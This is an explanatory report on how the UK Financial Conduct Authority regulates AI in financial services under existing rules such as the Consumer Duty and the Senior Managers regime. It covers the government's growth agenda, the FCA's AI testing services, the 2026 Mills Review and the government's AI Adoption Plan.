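# The UK Financial Conduct Authority's AI policy and the government's push for growth

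## What is the FCA, and how did it treat AI before the push for growth?

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms in the UK treat their customers and behave in markets. It has written no rules specifically for artificial intelligence (AI), so a bank or insurer that uses AI must follow the same rules as one that does not. The FCA also runs services that help firms test the technology. Much of this approach predates December 2024, when the government began pressing regulators to do more for economic growth. The approach has since become part of an argument about whether a regulator can promote growth without weakening consumer protection.

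The FCA took over from the Financial Services Authority on 1 April 2013. By its latest count, it regulates the conduct of around 35,500 firms. It decides which firms may enter the market, makes rules for them, supervises them and can punish them, in some cases through criminal prosecution. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of about 1,500 banks, insurers and other large institutions.

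Regulated firms pay the FCA's whole budget through fees. The FCA is independent, but it answers to the Treasury (the UK finance ministry) and to Parliament. According to the FCA's *Reporting to Treasury and Parliament*, the Treasury appoints the board, receives an annual report and can order an investigation if it suspects a serious regulatory failure. The FCA's leaders also appear before the House of Commons Treasury Committee three times a year for general questioning. Ministers therefore have several ways to influence the FCA, but they cannot change its objectives by themselves, because Parliament sets those in law.

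### The objectives in law

The main statute is the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. Under section 1B, the FCA has a "strategic objective", to make sure financial markets function well, and three "operational objectives": to secure an appropriate degree of protection for consumers, protect the integrity of the financial system, and promote effective competition in consumers' interests. People usually call these the primary objectives, and the FCA counts the strategic objective among them.

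Parliament gave the FCA a further duty through the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which became law on 29 June that year. The FCA must now also advance competitiveness and growth "so far as reasonably possible" and "as a secondary objective". The legal definition, reproduced in the FCA's *Our secondary objective*, is "facilitating" both "the international competitiveness of the economy of the United Kingdom", including financial services in particular, and "its growth in the medium to long term". Both are subject to alignment with relevant international standards.

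The new duty is "secondary" because it applies only while the FCA is already acting to advance a primary objective. When the duty took effect, the FCA explained in *Secondary international competitiveness and growth objective* (2023) that it "cannot be advanced on its own" and shapes how the FCA pursues its primary objectives. Suppose the FCA wants to stop lenders from burying charges in small print. It could impose a long standard form, or it could let each lender choose its own wording but require the lender to test whether customers understand it. If both methods protect borrowers equally well, the secondary objective is a reason to pick the one that costs lenders less or is easier for new entrants. It would not justify leaving the charges in small print to protect lenders' profits.

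The Act still gives the FCA some discretion. It requires an "appropriate" degree of consumer protection and leaves the FCA to judge what is appropriate. It also requires the FCA to advance "one or more" of the operational objectives, so a measure that promotes competition can go ahead, with growth as a supporting reason, even if it adds nothing to consumer protection. Growth cannot replace protection as the basis for a rule, but the FCA could lower the level of protection considerably without breaking the law if it came to think it had been too cautious.

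The secondary objective is also limited to what the Act calls general functions, meaning rule-making, general guidance and general policy. The FCA gave its approach to "sandboxes", where firms test new products under its supervision, as an example of general policy. The objective therefore covers the FCA's stance on AI, but not a decision to authorise or fine a particular firm. It does not extend to short-term growth, or to expanding the financial sector where that might harm the wider economy.

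FCA officials treated the new duty as a continuation of their existing work. Sheldon Mills, then the executive director for consumers and competition, spoke on the day the Act became law. In *How innovation and regulation in financial services can drive the UK's economic growth*, Mills (2023) argued that the FCA had always played a significant role in supporting innovation and growth, and that it welcomed the new objective. Two weeks later, the FCA wrote that the duty was "not about lowering the standards" on which trust in UK finance rests. It listed seven drivers of productivity, including innovation and trust, through which it expected to help the economy. By that reasoning, a scandal that frightened customers away would set back growth as well as consumer protection.

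### The Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers regime

The FCA has no AI rules, so it relies on two general sets of rules. One is the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023 for products on sale and since July 2024 for older "closed" ones. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed requirements cover product design, fair value, communication and customer support. Firms are held to a standard of reasonableness. Under the FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty*, what a firm must do depends on factors such as the product's risk and the customers' capabilities.

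The Senior Managers regime makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a firm's business. It first applied to banks, which had to get regulators' approval for each senior manager and submit a statement of that person's responsibilities, as the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* explains. A "duty of responsibility" was added on 10 May 2016. It lets the FCA act against a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in the area they manage and they failed to take the steps a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take. The regime later spread to insurers and most other authorised firms. The FCA and the PRA have since begun to reform it, with policy statements in April 2026 that the Treasury cites in *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*.

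A lender might use an AI model to approve or refuse personal loans without staff reading the applications. Under the Consumer Duty, the lender must still check whether the loans suit the people it sells them to and whether the price is fair, whatever the model recommends. It must also foresee obvious harms, such as lending to people who cannot repay, and look at who gets refused. An uneven refusal rate is not a breach in itself, because the FCA accepts that any risk assessment will leave some customers better off than others and may shut some out of the market altogether. But in its April 2024 policy paper, *AI Update*, the FCA warned that a firm whose AI embeds or amplifies bias, with worse results for some groups, "might not be acting in good faith" unless it can justify the difference objectively. At least once a year, the lender's board must review evidence on whether customers are getting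 good outcomes and plan a remedy if they are not.

An applicant rejected by a model can complain to the lender and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Finding out the reason for the rejection is harder. The FCA conceded that its framework "does not specifically address the transparency or explainability of AI systems". The Consumer Duty requires clear and timely communication, but data protection law, which a different regulator enforces, gives applicants a more specific right. If a decision is wholly automated and has legal or similarly significant effects, the lender must give meaningful information about the logic involved.

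Under the Senior Managers regime, someone at the lender must be accountable for the loan model. If the lender is a bank, the chief operations officer normally answers for technology systems and the chief risk officer for risk controls. A bank must also assign every activity, including the use of the loan model, to a senior manager. If the model goes wrong, the FCA can ask what that manager did to test it before launch and monitor it afterwards. The rules are looser for smaller firms. Those in the regime's "core" and "limited scope" categories do not have to fill the chief operations role or assign every activity to a senior manager, but each of their senior managers still has a statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to control the part of the business they manage.

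Neither set of rules includes a numerical threshold for how accurate the lender's model must be or how large a gap between groups is acceptable. This makes the rules easy to apply to technology nobody had in mind when the FCA wrote them, but firms have to guess what the FCA will later find reasonable.

### The FCA's position on AI, 2022 to 2024

The FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England published a joint discussion paper on AI on 11 October 2022, numbered *DP5/22* (2022) in the Bank's series. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA FCA joint discussion paper 22/4* (2022), one of its most significant questions was whether regulators could manage AI by clarifying existing rules or needed a new approach. The regulators were asking this eight months before the secondary growth objective became law, which matters for any attempt to trace the policy to pressure for growth.

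They also asked whether each firm should have a senior manager responsible for AI. Mondaq's *When AI meets the Consumer Duty* reported that the regulators were considering either a prescribed responsibility for AI or a certification requirement like the one that already covered algorithmic trading.

UK Finance (2023), the trade association for banks, found the existing framework "broadly fit for purpose" and thought a dedicated AI manager inappropriate because firms organise themselves so differently. For new risks, it preferred guidance on specific uses of AI to new rules. The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2023), which advises the FCA on consumers' interests, agreed in effect that AI needed "no separate regime" and that rules about outcomes would stay relevant longer than rules about technology. It disagreed about accountability, arguing that the existing Senior Managers regime was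 not sufficient and that the FCA should create a specific senior manager function covering AI from before deployment through to redress. It also wanted firms to keep records of decisions made by AI, and asked for guidance on the Consumer Duty with worked examples and case studies.

By early 2023 the banks and the consumer representatives both accepted that AI did not need its own rulebook. They disagreed about how much the FCA should add to the existing one, and the FCA eventually took a position closer to the banks'.

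The FCA set out that position in the *AI Update*. The Conservative government of the time had decided against AI legislation and had asked the main regulators to publish their approaches by 30 April 2024. The FCA did so on 22 April, as the law firm BCLP noted in *Emerging Themes in Financial Regulation*. The government had also given regulators five principles for AI, among them fairness, accountability and safety, and most of the *AI Update* matches existing FCA rules to them. The FCA described itself as "technology-agnostic", meaning that its rules do not usually require or forbid any particular technology. It reasoned that existing frameworks can mitigate many AI risks because those risks are not unique to AI. It argued that rules about outcomes leave firms freer to innovate and also protect consumers better, because they cover harms that nobody has yet thought to prohibit.

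The FCA reported that respondents to the senior manager question had found existing governance structures sufficient. Its account did not mention the Consumer Panel's contrary answer. The FCA also did not provide the case studies the Panel had wanted. The passages on the Consumer Duty mention chatbots and risk assessments in a few sentences and leave the rest to firms.

Growth was already part of the FCA's reasoning before the December 2024 demand. The *AI Update* lists the secondary objective directly after the primary ones, and in the foreword Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, wrote that the secondary objective gave the FCA "a clear path" to foster technological exploration. Three months later the FCA published its first annual report on the objective. An earlier version of the FCA's *Our secondary objective* summarises that report as showing how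 the FCA had put competitiveness and growth "at the heart of the FCA".

The 2024 *AI Update* left the FCA more room to add rules for AI than its later statements did. "Regulation will have to adapt as well," Rusu wrote, and the FCA said that the complexity of AI models might call for more attention to testing, validation and explainability. It promised to keep watching and to consider "future regulatory adaptations if needed". It was also worried about financial firms' dependence on a few large technology companies, and noted that a planned regime for "critical third parties" could bring an important AI supplier under regulators' oversight if the Treasury designated it. The FCA still relies on the same rules, but its present web page on AI says it plans no extra regulations for AI and gives support for "UK growth and competitiveness" as a reason.

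In public, the FCA tried to sound encouraging. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told an investment industry conference on 5 June 2024 that the regulator was not looking to "put the brakes" on AI (Dojan, 2024, *FCA not looking to 'put brakes' on technology and AI innovation*). He added that the governance of AI should follow the Consumer Duty and the rules on market integrity.

On 17 October 2024, *Ten years of FCA innovation* (Rusu, 2024) announced the AI Lab, a group of services to help firms develop and test AI. The lab built on a decade of similar work, including the first regulatory sandbox run by a financial regulator, in which firms try products on real customers under supervision, and a later Digital Sandbox, which supplies artificial data for experiments at an earlier stage. The Digital Sandbox had become permanent in August 2023, and AI projects made up almost half of the applications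 to it, 53 in all. One user, Finexos, had built an AI tool to help lenders judge whether borrowers could afford a loan.

The Lab began with four parts. The AI Spotlight was a place for firms to show working examples, and the AI Sprint was a workshop planned for January 2025. A "supercharged" sandbox, still only a plan in October 2024, would offer more computing power and richer data. The AI Input Zone was an online consultation in which the FCA would ask how well its framework suited AI and how it might need to change.

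Rusu presented all this as good for both consumers and growth, but the evidence in the speech was mostly about growth. Firms from the FCA's sandbox were 50% more likely than their peers to raise funding. Some of that gap may exist because the FCA chooses which firms to admit, and raising money is weak evidence of how customers fared. The Input Zone was due to open in November 2024, a month before the Prime Minister wrote to the FCA about growth.

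## What did the government ask for, and what did the FCA promise on AI?

The government's first request about AI was a mild one, made in the remit letter that the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, sent the FCA on 14 November 2024. A remit letter sets out the government economic policies that the FCA should have regard to. The FCA must consider the recommendations and reply every year, but it does not have to follow them. In HM Treasury's *Recommendations for the Financial Conduct Authority* (2024), Reeves called growth the government's "defining mission" and wanted the FCA to help firms invest in new technologies, "including the safe adoption of Artificial Intelligence". The letter does not mention AI again, and the formal list of policies attached to it covers innovation only in general terms.

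Reeves also asked the FCA to consider how it could "enable informed and responsible risk-taking" by firms and their customers, while still protecting vulnerable people. She acknowledged that this involved "difficult trade-offs" and promised the government's support in making them. She did not want problems at one firm to lead to "an over-correction".

On 24 December the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, Reeves and the Business Secretary wrote to regulators across the economy. The copy sent to the aviation regulator, 10 Downing Street's *A new approach to ensure regulators and regulations support growth* (2024), asks for "five measurable commitments or changes" that the regulator could make in the next year "within a tolerable level of risk". The ministers did not define a tolerable level or mention AI, and neither letter asked for a promise not to regulate AI.

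### The FCA's reply

The FCA's board held an extra meeting on 14 January 2025 to review a draft reply. According to the FCA's *Minutes* (2025), the board supported the draft but wanted it to stress the importance of agreeing on risk with the government and Parliament. Members also checked that the commitments fitted the five-year strategy the FCA was then drafting.

The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, replied on the deadline, 16 January. Ministers had asked for five commitments, and the FCA's *A new approach to ensure regulators and regulations support growth* (2025) contained dozens, from simpler mortgage rules to the possible removal of the £100 limit on contactless payments. On AI, the FCA said it would avoid "additional regulations for AI by relying on existing frameworks".

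Rathi listed the AI promise among the things the FCA had "already planned" for 2025, separately from the proposals that would "go further". He was writing to ministers who wanted new ideas, so he had little reason to present a new concession as an existing plan. This is fairly good evidence that the December letter did not create the policy. Reeves's November letter may still have had some influence, but the FCA had been relying on existing rules since at least the *AI Update* of April 2024.

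The promise made the policy firmer. The *AI Update* had left open the possibility of new rules. Nine months later, the FCA told the Prime Minister that it would add no AI regulations, at least that year. The FCA could still change its position, but it would now have to explain the change to ministers to whom it had promised the opposite.

Another commitment, which Rathi did present as new, may matter as much for AI. In future consultations on consumer protection, the FCA would ask whether the Consumer Duty was sufficient before turning to new rules. For example, if the FCA found that insurers' pricing models were overcharging some groups of customers, it would first ask whether the Duty's fair value requirements already dealt with the problem, and write a rule only if they did not.

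By July the FCA had broadened its test. In its first annual response to the remit letter, the FCA (2025) told Reeves that it would look to existing law and rules, "particularly the Consumer Duty", before deciding whether "any new rules or guidance" were needed. This made guidance harder to justify too, though it is milder than new rules and both the banks and the Consumer Panel had asked for it on AI in 2023.

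### The request for "tolerable failures"

Rathi wrote in January 2025 that if the FCA was to allow more risk, the government and Parliament would have to accept that "there will be failures" and that the FCA would not stop all harm. He suggested that "metrics for tolerable failures within the overall system" could help.

Mortgages are an example of what he had in mind. The FCA told Reeves in July 2025 that more flexible affordability tests would help first-time buyers to borrow but might lead to more defaults. A metric could be the number of extra defaults the country would accept for a given number of extra homeowners. If defaults stayed within that limit, MPs would have less reason to treat them as a failure by the regulator.

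The FCA raised the idea repeatedly. In the July 2025 letter, Rathi wrote that metrics for "tolerable failures" or "tolerable harm" had been "discussed". In another letter to Reeves, which Nelson reported in *FCA commits to Consumer Duty changes to 'remove disproportionate burdens'*, he described work on metrics to express the government's "degree of tolerance for consumer harm". In January 2026 he asked for clarity about the government's risk appetite, according to a summary of the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the Chief Executive of the FCA* (2026).

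Rathi asked again on 9 July 2026, eighteen months after his first request. In the FCA's *Recommendations for the Financial Conduct Authority (section 1JA FSMA)* (2026), he told Reeves that the government "should be clear" about how it wanted to balance growth against "the overall risk appetite and associated risk metrics", and that these were not decisions "for the regulator alone". Ministers had evidently still not settled the matter. Perhaps no minister had published a tolerable number of failures because they would have to defend it to the people harmed.

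This means the FCA agreed to take more risk on AI without an agreed limit on the harm that might follow. It has to judge for itself how many customers a badly designed model may hurt before the regulator should step in, and it cannot be sure that ministers will support its judgement afterwards.

### Rebalancing risk in the 2025–2030 strategy

In March 2025 the FCA published a five-year plan, *Strategy 2025–2030*, based on its argument about risk. In the foreword, the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, wrote that people had too often focused on the risks of a decision "rather than the lost opportunity of taking none". The FCA calls the remedy "rebalancing risk". It argues that regulators have made the financial system much stronger since the financial crisis, and that trying to eliminate all risk would stifle the innovation and competition that benefit consumers.

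The strategy applies this to the FCA's own decisions, to markets and to consumers. Stricter entry standards prevent harm but make it harder for new firms to compete, which affects prices and service. In wholesale markets, AI could help traders respond faster to new information but could also increase volatility and market abuse. Consumers who keep their money in easy-access accounts avoid losses but may miss better returns.

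The FCA admitted in the passage on consumers that "while the majority may benefit, a minority may not get the outcome" they hoped for. It was discussing its plans for financial advice, but the same reasoning could apply to AI. A lender using an AI model might approve many people whom older methods would have turned away, including some who could not repay their loans. The FCA did not say how large a minority it would accept.

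The FCA has good reason to count lost opportunities. A person who never gets a useful loan is unlikely to complain to the FCA, so a regulator that responds only to visible harm will tend to be too cautious. But lost opportunities are hard to measure, and firms that want to sell a product have an incentive to exaggerate them. Without good estimates, "rebalancing" could justify almost any level of protection.

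The FCA promised an "increasingly tech-positive approach" and said its innovation services had helped more than 200 financial firms test AI and machine learning. It would rely on existing standards "where possible" instead of "prescriptive, new rules". This commitment covers all technology and leaves more room for exceptions than the January promise on AI.

The FCA also planned less intensive supervision for firms "demonstrably seeking to do the right thing". That could weaken its approach to AI, because rules without numerical thresholds depend on supervisors checking how firms' models affect customers. The strategy's measures of success include financial exports, use of the FCA's innovation services and customer satisfaction, but none is specific to AI.

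### The Leeds Reforms

Reeves announced the Leeds Reforms on 15 July 2025, alongside a ten-year plan called the Financial Services Growth and Competitiveness Strategy. The reforms affect AI mostly indirectly, by changing the general protections the FCA relies on: the Senior Managers regime, the Consumer Duty and the Financial Ombudsman Service.

The government wanted to halve the burden of the Senior Managers regime on firms. It also proposed to take the certification of less senior staff out of statute and leave it to regulators' rules. The FCA had already planned to make the regime more flexible, and it told Reeves in July 2026 that it was keeping strict standards of individual accountability. An executive should therefore still be answerable for a bank's loan model. But the Consumer Panel's proposal for a new senior manager function covering AI is less likely to succeed when the regime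 is being slimmed down.

The changes to the Consumer Duty are aimed at wholesale firms, which deal mainly with other businesses. Nelson reported that Rathi set out a four-point plan to remove "disproportionate burdens" from wholesale firms. A lender that uses AI to assess members of the public would still have to comply with the Duty.

The proposals for the Ombudsman could affect that lender's customers more. The Ombudsman decides complaints according to what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. Under the July 2025 proposals, it would have to find that a firm acted fairly if the firm complied with the relevant FCA rules. That test is easy to apply when a rule is precise, but a rejected borrower who blames an AI model would often have to rely on the Consumer Duty, which is much broader. It therefore matters whether the Ombudsman can consider the Duty.

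The FCA and the Treasury disagreed over whether the Duty could be excluded from the Ombudsman's scope, according to a summary of evidence to the Treasury Committee (2026) on 24 March. The FCA opposed an exclusion and expected customers to remain able to take such cases to the Ombudsman. With an exclusion, the borrower would lose a free way to enforce the main consumer protection the FCA applies to AI.

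Rathi told the Treasury Committee in January 2026 that the FCA had completed nine of about 30 reforms in the package, and that some of the others needed legislation. He had written to the Prime Minister in December 2025 with new growth measures. These included completing the redress reforms and preparing to let some early-stage firms do regulated business before full authorisation, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA letters to the Prime Minister*. The second measure could help AI start-ups, among others, reach customers sooner.

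Ministers also began formal reviews of the FCA's performance. The Economic Secretary to the Treasury, the minister responsible for financial services, held the first on 21 July 2025, six days after the Leeds announcement, and another followed in February 2026. The reviews cover the government's economic policy as well as the FCA's legal objectives. They let ministers regularly ask about growth without changing the law.

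### The Regulatory Innovation Office and the AI Growth Lab

The government set up the Regulatory Innovation Office in October 2024 to speed up regulators' handling of new technologies, but the office has only a slight connection with the FCA's AI policy. Its first priorities were in other fields, such as space, drones and AI in healthcare. The FCA did not mention the office in its January 2025 reply or in its five-year strategy.

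In October 2025 the government proposed the AI Growth Lab, with sandboxes in which firms could test AI products while some rules were temporarily relaxed. By then the FCA had run its own sandboxes for about a decade and had opened its AI Lab. The government's main plan for AI in finance, published in July 2026, mentions neither the office nor the Growth Lab.

### The AI Adoption Plan

That plan, the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), appeared on the government's website on 14 July. It makes non-binding recommendations to government, regulators and industry, based on discussions with firms, trade bodies and regulators.

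| Recommendation | Who would act | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make regulators' expectations clearer and their services easier to use | Regulators | High |
| 2. Review financial advice from general-purpose chatbots | FCA, then government | High |
| 3. Agree a voluntary label for AI-driven services | Industry | High |
| 4. Speed up oversight of critical AI and cloud suppliers | Treasury and regulators | High |
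| 5. Share reports of AI incidents and near misses | Industry | Medium |
| 6. Create a voluntary scheme to vet AI suppliers | Industry | Medium |
| 7. Get firms to commit to AI training | Treasury and the sector's skills body | High |
| 8. Develop an AI skills plan for the sector | Treasury and industry | High |
| 9. Make it easier to recruit AI specialists from abroad | Treasury and Home Office | Medium |
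| 10. Set standards for payments made by AI agents | Government, regulators and industry | High |

The first recommendation largely supports the FCA's position. Firms strongly preferred the existing approach over a new regime for AI, and the plan proposes that regulators confirm they will keep that approach. But the plan adds that AI may raise new questions that "may warrant a targeted response". That leaves more room for regulation than Rathi's January 2025 promise.

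Firms also wanted more help applying the rules. They found guidance scattered and sandbox places limited, and they asked how the Consumer Duty and accountability rules apply to particular uses of AI. The Consumer Panel had asked for much the same in 2023. Such help would serve both growth and consumer protection, since a firm that does not know what the rules require may avoid a useful product or launch a harmful one.

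In a few areas the plan favours more regulation. It proposes that the authorities assess major AI and cloud companies for oversight under the critical third parties regime. It also asks for clear rules, with new legislation if necessary, on who is liable when something goes wrong with agentic payments, which an AI system makes on a customer's behalf. But the incident reports and the vetting of suppliers would be voluntary, and the plan gives them only medium priority.

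### The 2026 Bill and the new Chancellor

The government has also been changing the law that governs the FCA. HM Treasury's *Consultation Response Regulatory Environment Reforms*, published in May 2026, set out plans to shorten the deadlines for authorising firms and approving senior managers. The FCA would also have to produce a long-term strategy at least every five years and have regard to the Treasury's recommendations when preparing it, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons explained in *HM Treasury response to regulatory cross-cutting reforms consultation*. These changes are not specific to AI, but they would tie a Chancellor's remit letter more closely to the strategy that sets the FCA's priorities.

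The Financial Services and Markets Bill was in committee in the House of Lords in June and was still before Parliament in early November. Salem and Borley (2026), in *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*, welcomed the bill's potential to reduce delays. They argued that waiting for a decision holds back new firms more than the rules do. Rathi had told the Prime Minister that the FCA met its legal deadlines in 98.5% of cases, but Salem and Borley pointed out that the time limit starts only when an application is "complete". They accused regulators of calling applications incomplete to gain time. If they are right, the FCA could help some AI start-ups by deciding faster, without reducing consumer protection.

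Labour changed its leadership in the summer of 2026, and John Healey replaced Reeves as Chancellor. Lucy Rigby, who had carried out the FCA's February performance review, returned as Economic Secretary. The reforms continued under the new leadership. By 10 August the FCA and the Ombudsman had restated their commitment to redress reform, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA/FOS to continue 'working closely with the government' on redress reform* (2026).

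Healey did send a remit letter on 28 October 2026, but it went to the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system. In HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), he committed the government to delivering the ten-year strategy Reeves had launched and wrote that a deeper understanding of AI's risks was "critical to fostering its safe adoption".

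The committee gets a new remit every year, but HM Treasury has to send recommendations to the FCA only once in each Parliament. Healey does not appear to have sent the FCA a separate letter. In July 2026, Rathi was still replying to Reeves's letter of November 2024, which seems to remain in force.

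## What has the FCA done about AI since 2025?

After promising to add no AI regulations, the FCA focused on helping firms use AI under existing rules. In *AI for growth*, a speech given on 29 April 2025, Jessica Rusu (2025) argued that the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers regime provided "enough regulatory bite", so the FCA did not need to write new rules. Three-quarters of firms had adopted some form of AI, but mostly for internal work. Executives kept asking Rusu whether they could use it with customers, and the answer was yes. If doubt about the rules was holding firms back, the FCA could help them without changing any rules.

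### Testing AI with the regulator

The FCA's AI Lab runs two testing services for projects at different stages. One of them, the Supercharged Sandbox, is for firms that are still experimenting, and the chipmaker Nvidia supports it. In *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services*, a speech at a showcase for the participants, Mills said that the FCA had chosen 23 firms from 132 applications.

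AI Live Testing, which Rusu announced in the April 2025 speech, is for firms that are nearly ready to use an AI system in the market. Any firm that provides or supports financial services in the UK can apply, according to Faculty's *FCA to pilot AI Live Testing initiative for UK financial firms*. The FCA looks at how mature a firm's prototype is before selecting the firm. Each group of firms then tests for about six months.

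The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* divide live testing into discovery, framework validation, and testing and evaluation of the system. For example, a bank might bring a chatbot for customers who have fallen behind on their loans. The bank would first explain the model, its risks and who oversees it. It would then go through its planned checks with the FCA, including whether it could tell when the chatbot missed signs of distress, before testing the chatbot itself. FCA staff and Advai, the FCA's technical partner, would advise the bank throughout.

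The FCA describes this as support and oversight. Unlike the government with its proposed AI Growth Lab, it does not present the test as an exemption from the rules. If the chatbot talked a customer into an unaffordable repayment plan, the bank should therefore owe the same redress as it would outside the test, and its senior managers should be just as accountable.

Rusu promised participants "regulatory support and comfort", but it is unclear how much a firm could rely on that later. After spending six months helping a bank design its tests, the FCA would find it awkward to call them inadequate, even if it kept the legal right to do so.

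The first group had seven members: Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. *UK financial services AI* (Braidwood, 2026) reports that the FCA picked eight more in April 2026. With the 23 firms in the sandbox, the total is at most 38, or about one in a thousand of the firms the FCA regulates. Most firms can therefore benefit only from what the FCA learns and passes on.

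The FCA hoped to learn how to turn broad principles into good results for customers, and where firms struggle to interpret the rules. It said early on that testing was helping the first group with questions about evaluation, monitoring and governance, but gave no results. The FCA promised to publish an evaluation in *FS25/5* (2025), its summary of 67 responses to its plans, but does not appear to have done so yet. An October 2026 paper on good and poor practice included some of the lessons.

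### A request for AI standards in mortgages

In December 2025 the FCA had to decide whether the mortgage market needed its own AI standards. It had asked for views on its mortgage rules, and its feedback statement, FS25/6, recorded a "strong consensus" that AI should improve mortgage advice without replacing human advisers. Respondents agreed that a qualified adviser should sign off any AI recommendation. Several asked for more rules and guidance, and some wanted defined standards on transparency, suitability and liability because AI tools can invent facts or work from incomplete data.

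The FCA replied that existing frameworks "can already manage many of the risks" of new technologies, but it did not identify the others. It said it would consider the comments in its wider work on financial advice. Tuahene (2025) overstated the FCA's claim in the trade press article *Consumer Duty and SM&CR already able to manage AI advice risks*, reporting that the frameworks could handle "any risks with AI".

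Suppose a broker's AI tool recommends a five-year fixed rate to a couple who plan to move in two years, and they later face a large early repayment charge. Existing rules require the broker to avoid causing foreseeable harm, and the broker cannot escape that duty by blaming the software. But the Consumer Duty does not specify whether an adviser should have read the recommendation before the couple saw it, or how the broker and its software supplier should share the cost. Respondents wanted standards for questions like these.

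### The Mills Review

The FCA's board also asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. The FCA invited comments in January 2026 and published the result on 6 July as *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026).

Mills was an insider, and expresses pride in the foreword at having helped to build the Consumer Duty. The review concludes that the FCA's approach, including the Duty, "remains sound". The review did draw on outside evidence from 140 written submissions, eight focus groups in London and Leeds, and an online survey of 5,026 people with bank or savings accounts.

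In the survey, 36% of people said they would use AI that only assists them with their finances, 30% would use AI that acts with their permission, and 20% would use AI that acts by itself within goals they had set. The FCA equated the 20% to 11 million adults. These answers are a weak forecast because people were reacting to descriptions of possible products. Only 16% of those who manage any personal finances said they already used AI to help.

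Survey respondents most often said that clear protection if something went wrong would make them more willing to use AI (32%), followed by evidence of accuracy (30%). Convenience mattered less, and 24% said nothing would persuade them. This supports the FCA's argument that trust helps growth. If people would act as they told the survey, a regulator that weakened consumer protection to speed up AI adoption could slow it instead.

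Mills expected four main shifts:

- Firms will hand more of their work to AI, while staff move from doing tasks to approving and monitoring them.
- Customers will delegate to AI agents, which might compare savings accounts and move money between them continuously.
- Whoever controls those agents will gain power over the banks and insurers whose products they rank.
- Fraud and cyberattacks will become faster, cheaper and more persuasive, although defenders can use the same technology.

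The authorities were already worried about the last of these. Anthropic's release of its Claude Mythos model had led the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury to hold urgent talks with the largest firms about cyber risks, as Slaughter and May noted in *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026).

The submissions broadly supported the existing framework, and no firm wanted to change the accountability model in the Senior Managers regime. But respondents expected the rules to become harder to apply. For example, a firm may struggle to show that a price is fair if an AI system sets a different one for each customer and keeps changing it. Many firms reported that they had little insight into or control over the models they bought, although they expected to be held responsible for the results. Consumer advisers reported that people were already making poor decisions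 because of inaccurate AI-generated information.

Mills made seven recommendations for the FCA to consider.

| Recommendation | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| 1. Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter | Reviewing the line between AI services that need authorisation and those that do not |
| 2. Strengthen system-wide coordination and oversight | Watching the AI models and suppliers that many firms share |
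| 3. Monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the framework | Working out how accountability operates as AI does more |
| 4. Scale up the AI Lab | Building the FCA's own ability to assess AI models, without certifying them |
| 5. Enable the foundations for agentic finance | Agreeing how to identify and authorise AI agents, and who answers for them |
| 6. Build an AI-enabled supervisory model | Using AI to detect harm across firms, with people still making the decisions |
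| 7. Develop a public-interest financial capability service | Offering free AI-based guidance on matters such as debt, pensions and fraud |

The sixth recommendation would let supervisors see harm that no single firm can detect. For example, if 40 lenders use the same credit model, an update from its supplier might lead each of them to turn away a few more self-employed applicants, too few for any one lender to investigate. The FCA could spot the pattern if it could compare results across all 40 in near real time.

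To do that, the FCA would need firms to supply more structured and timely data, so firms could face new reporting demands even if it adds no extra AI rules. The FCA would also have to go well beyond its use of AI in April 2025, when it had a voice bot to direct callers and was experimenting with language models to analyse documents.

Mills linked the fifth recommendation to the secondary objective, arguing that early certainty about AI agents would attract investment to the UK. Mills preferred to develop standards through Open Finance, a project to let customers share data about their savings, pensions and insurance securely between providers, but conceded that AI might spread faster than this work could be completed. In that case, agents could be managing people's savings before anyone had agreed how to check the agents' instructions or who should pay for their mistakes.

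The review's annex on economic growth contains no estimate of how much AI would add to the economy. It lists ways AI could help, such as cutting firms' costs and making it easier for people to switch products. Its figures measure existing problems more than the effects of AI. For example, it cites an estimate that greater financial inclusion would be worth about £6.4 billion a year, but gives no estimate of how much of that value AI could deliver.

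It also notes that around £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. If AI agents moved all of it to accounts paying one percentage point more, savers would gain £3 billion a year. Most of that would be a transfer from banks to savers, so the economy as a whole would grow by much less. Mills recognised that banks might have less stable funding for loans to small businesses, and that some of the benefit could go abroad if agents favoured foreign investments.

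### The FCA's response

The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, welcomed the review on the day it came out and said its recommendations built on work the FCA was already doing. Rusu gave a fuller response on 19 October 2026 in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work.

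Rusu said the FCA would work with industry, other regulators and leading AI developers on a framework for agents that act for customers. The framework would cover how to identify an agent, what authority a customer has given it and who is accountable for its actions. The FCA set no deadline. Rusu also said that reports of major incidents should include significant AI failures and near misses, which goes further than the voluntary sharing that the government's AI Adoption Plan proposed in July.

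On the same day the FCA published its paper on good and poor practice, *AI in financial services* (FCA, 2026). The Consumer Panel and the Treasury Committee had both called for guidance. The FCA took its examples from the AI Lab, its supervision of firms and discussions with industry. They cover three main areas:

- **Consumer outcomes:** firms should test how their AI performs for different groups of customers. A lender might find that its model works well on average but wrongly rejects people with irregular incomes.
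- **Governance:** firms should be clear about who is responsible for an AI system. They also remain responsible for AI services that they buy from others.
- **Operational resilience:** firms should prepare for disruption, such as a supplier's model suddenly becoming unavailable.

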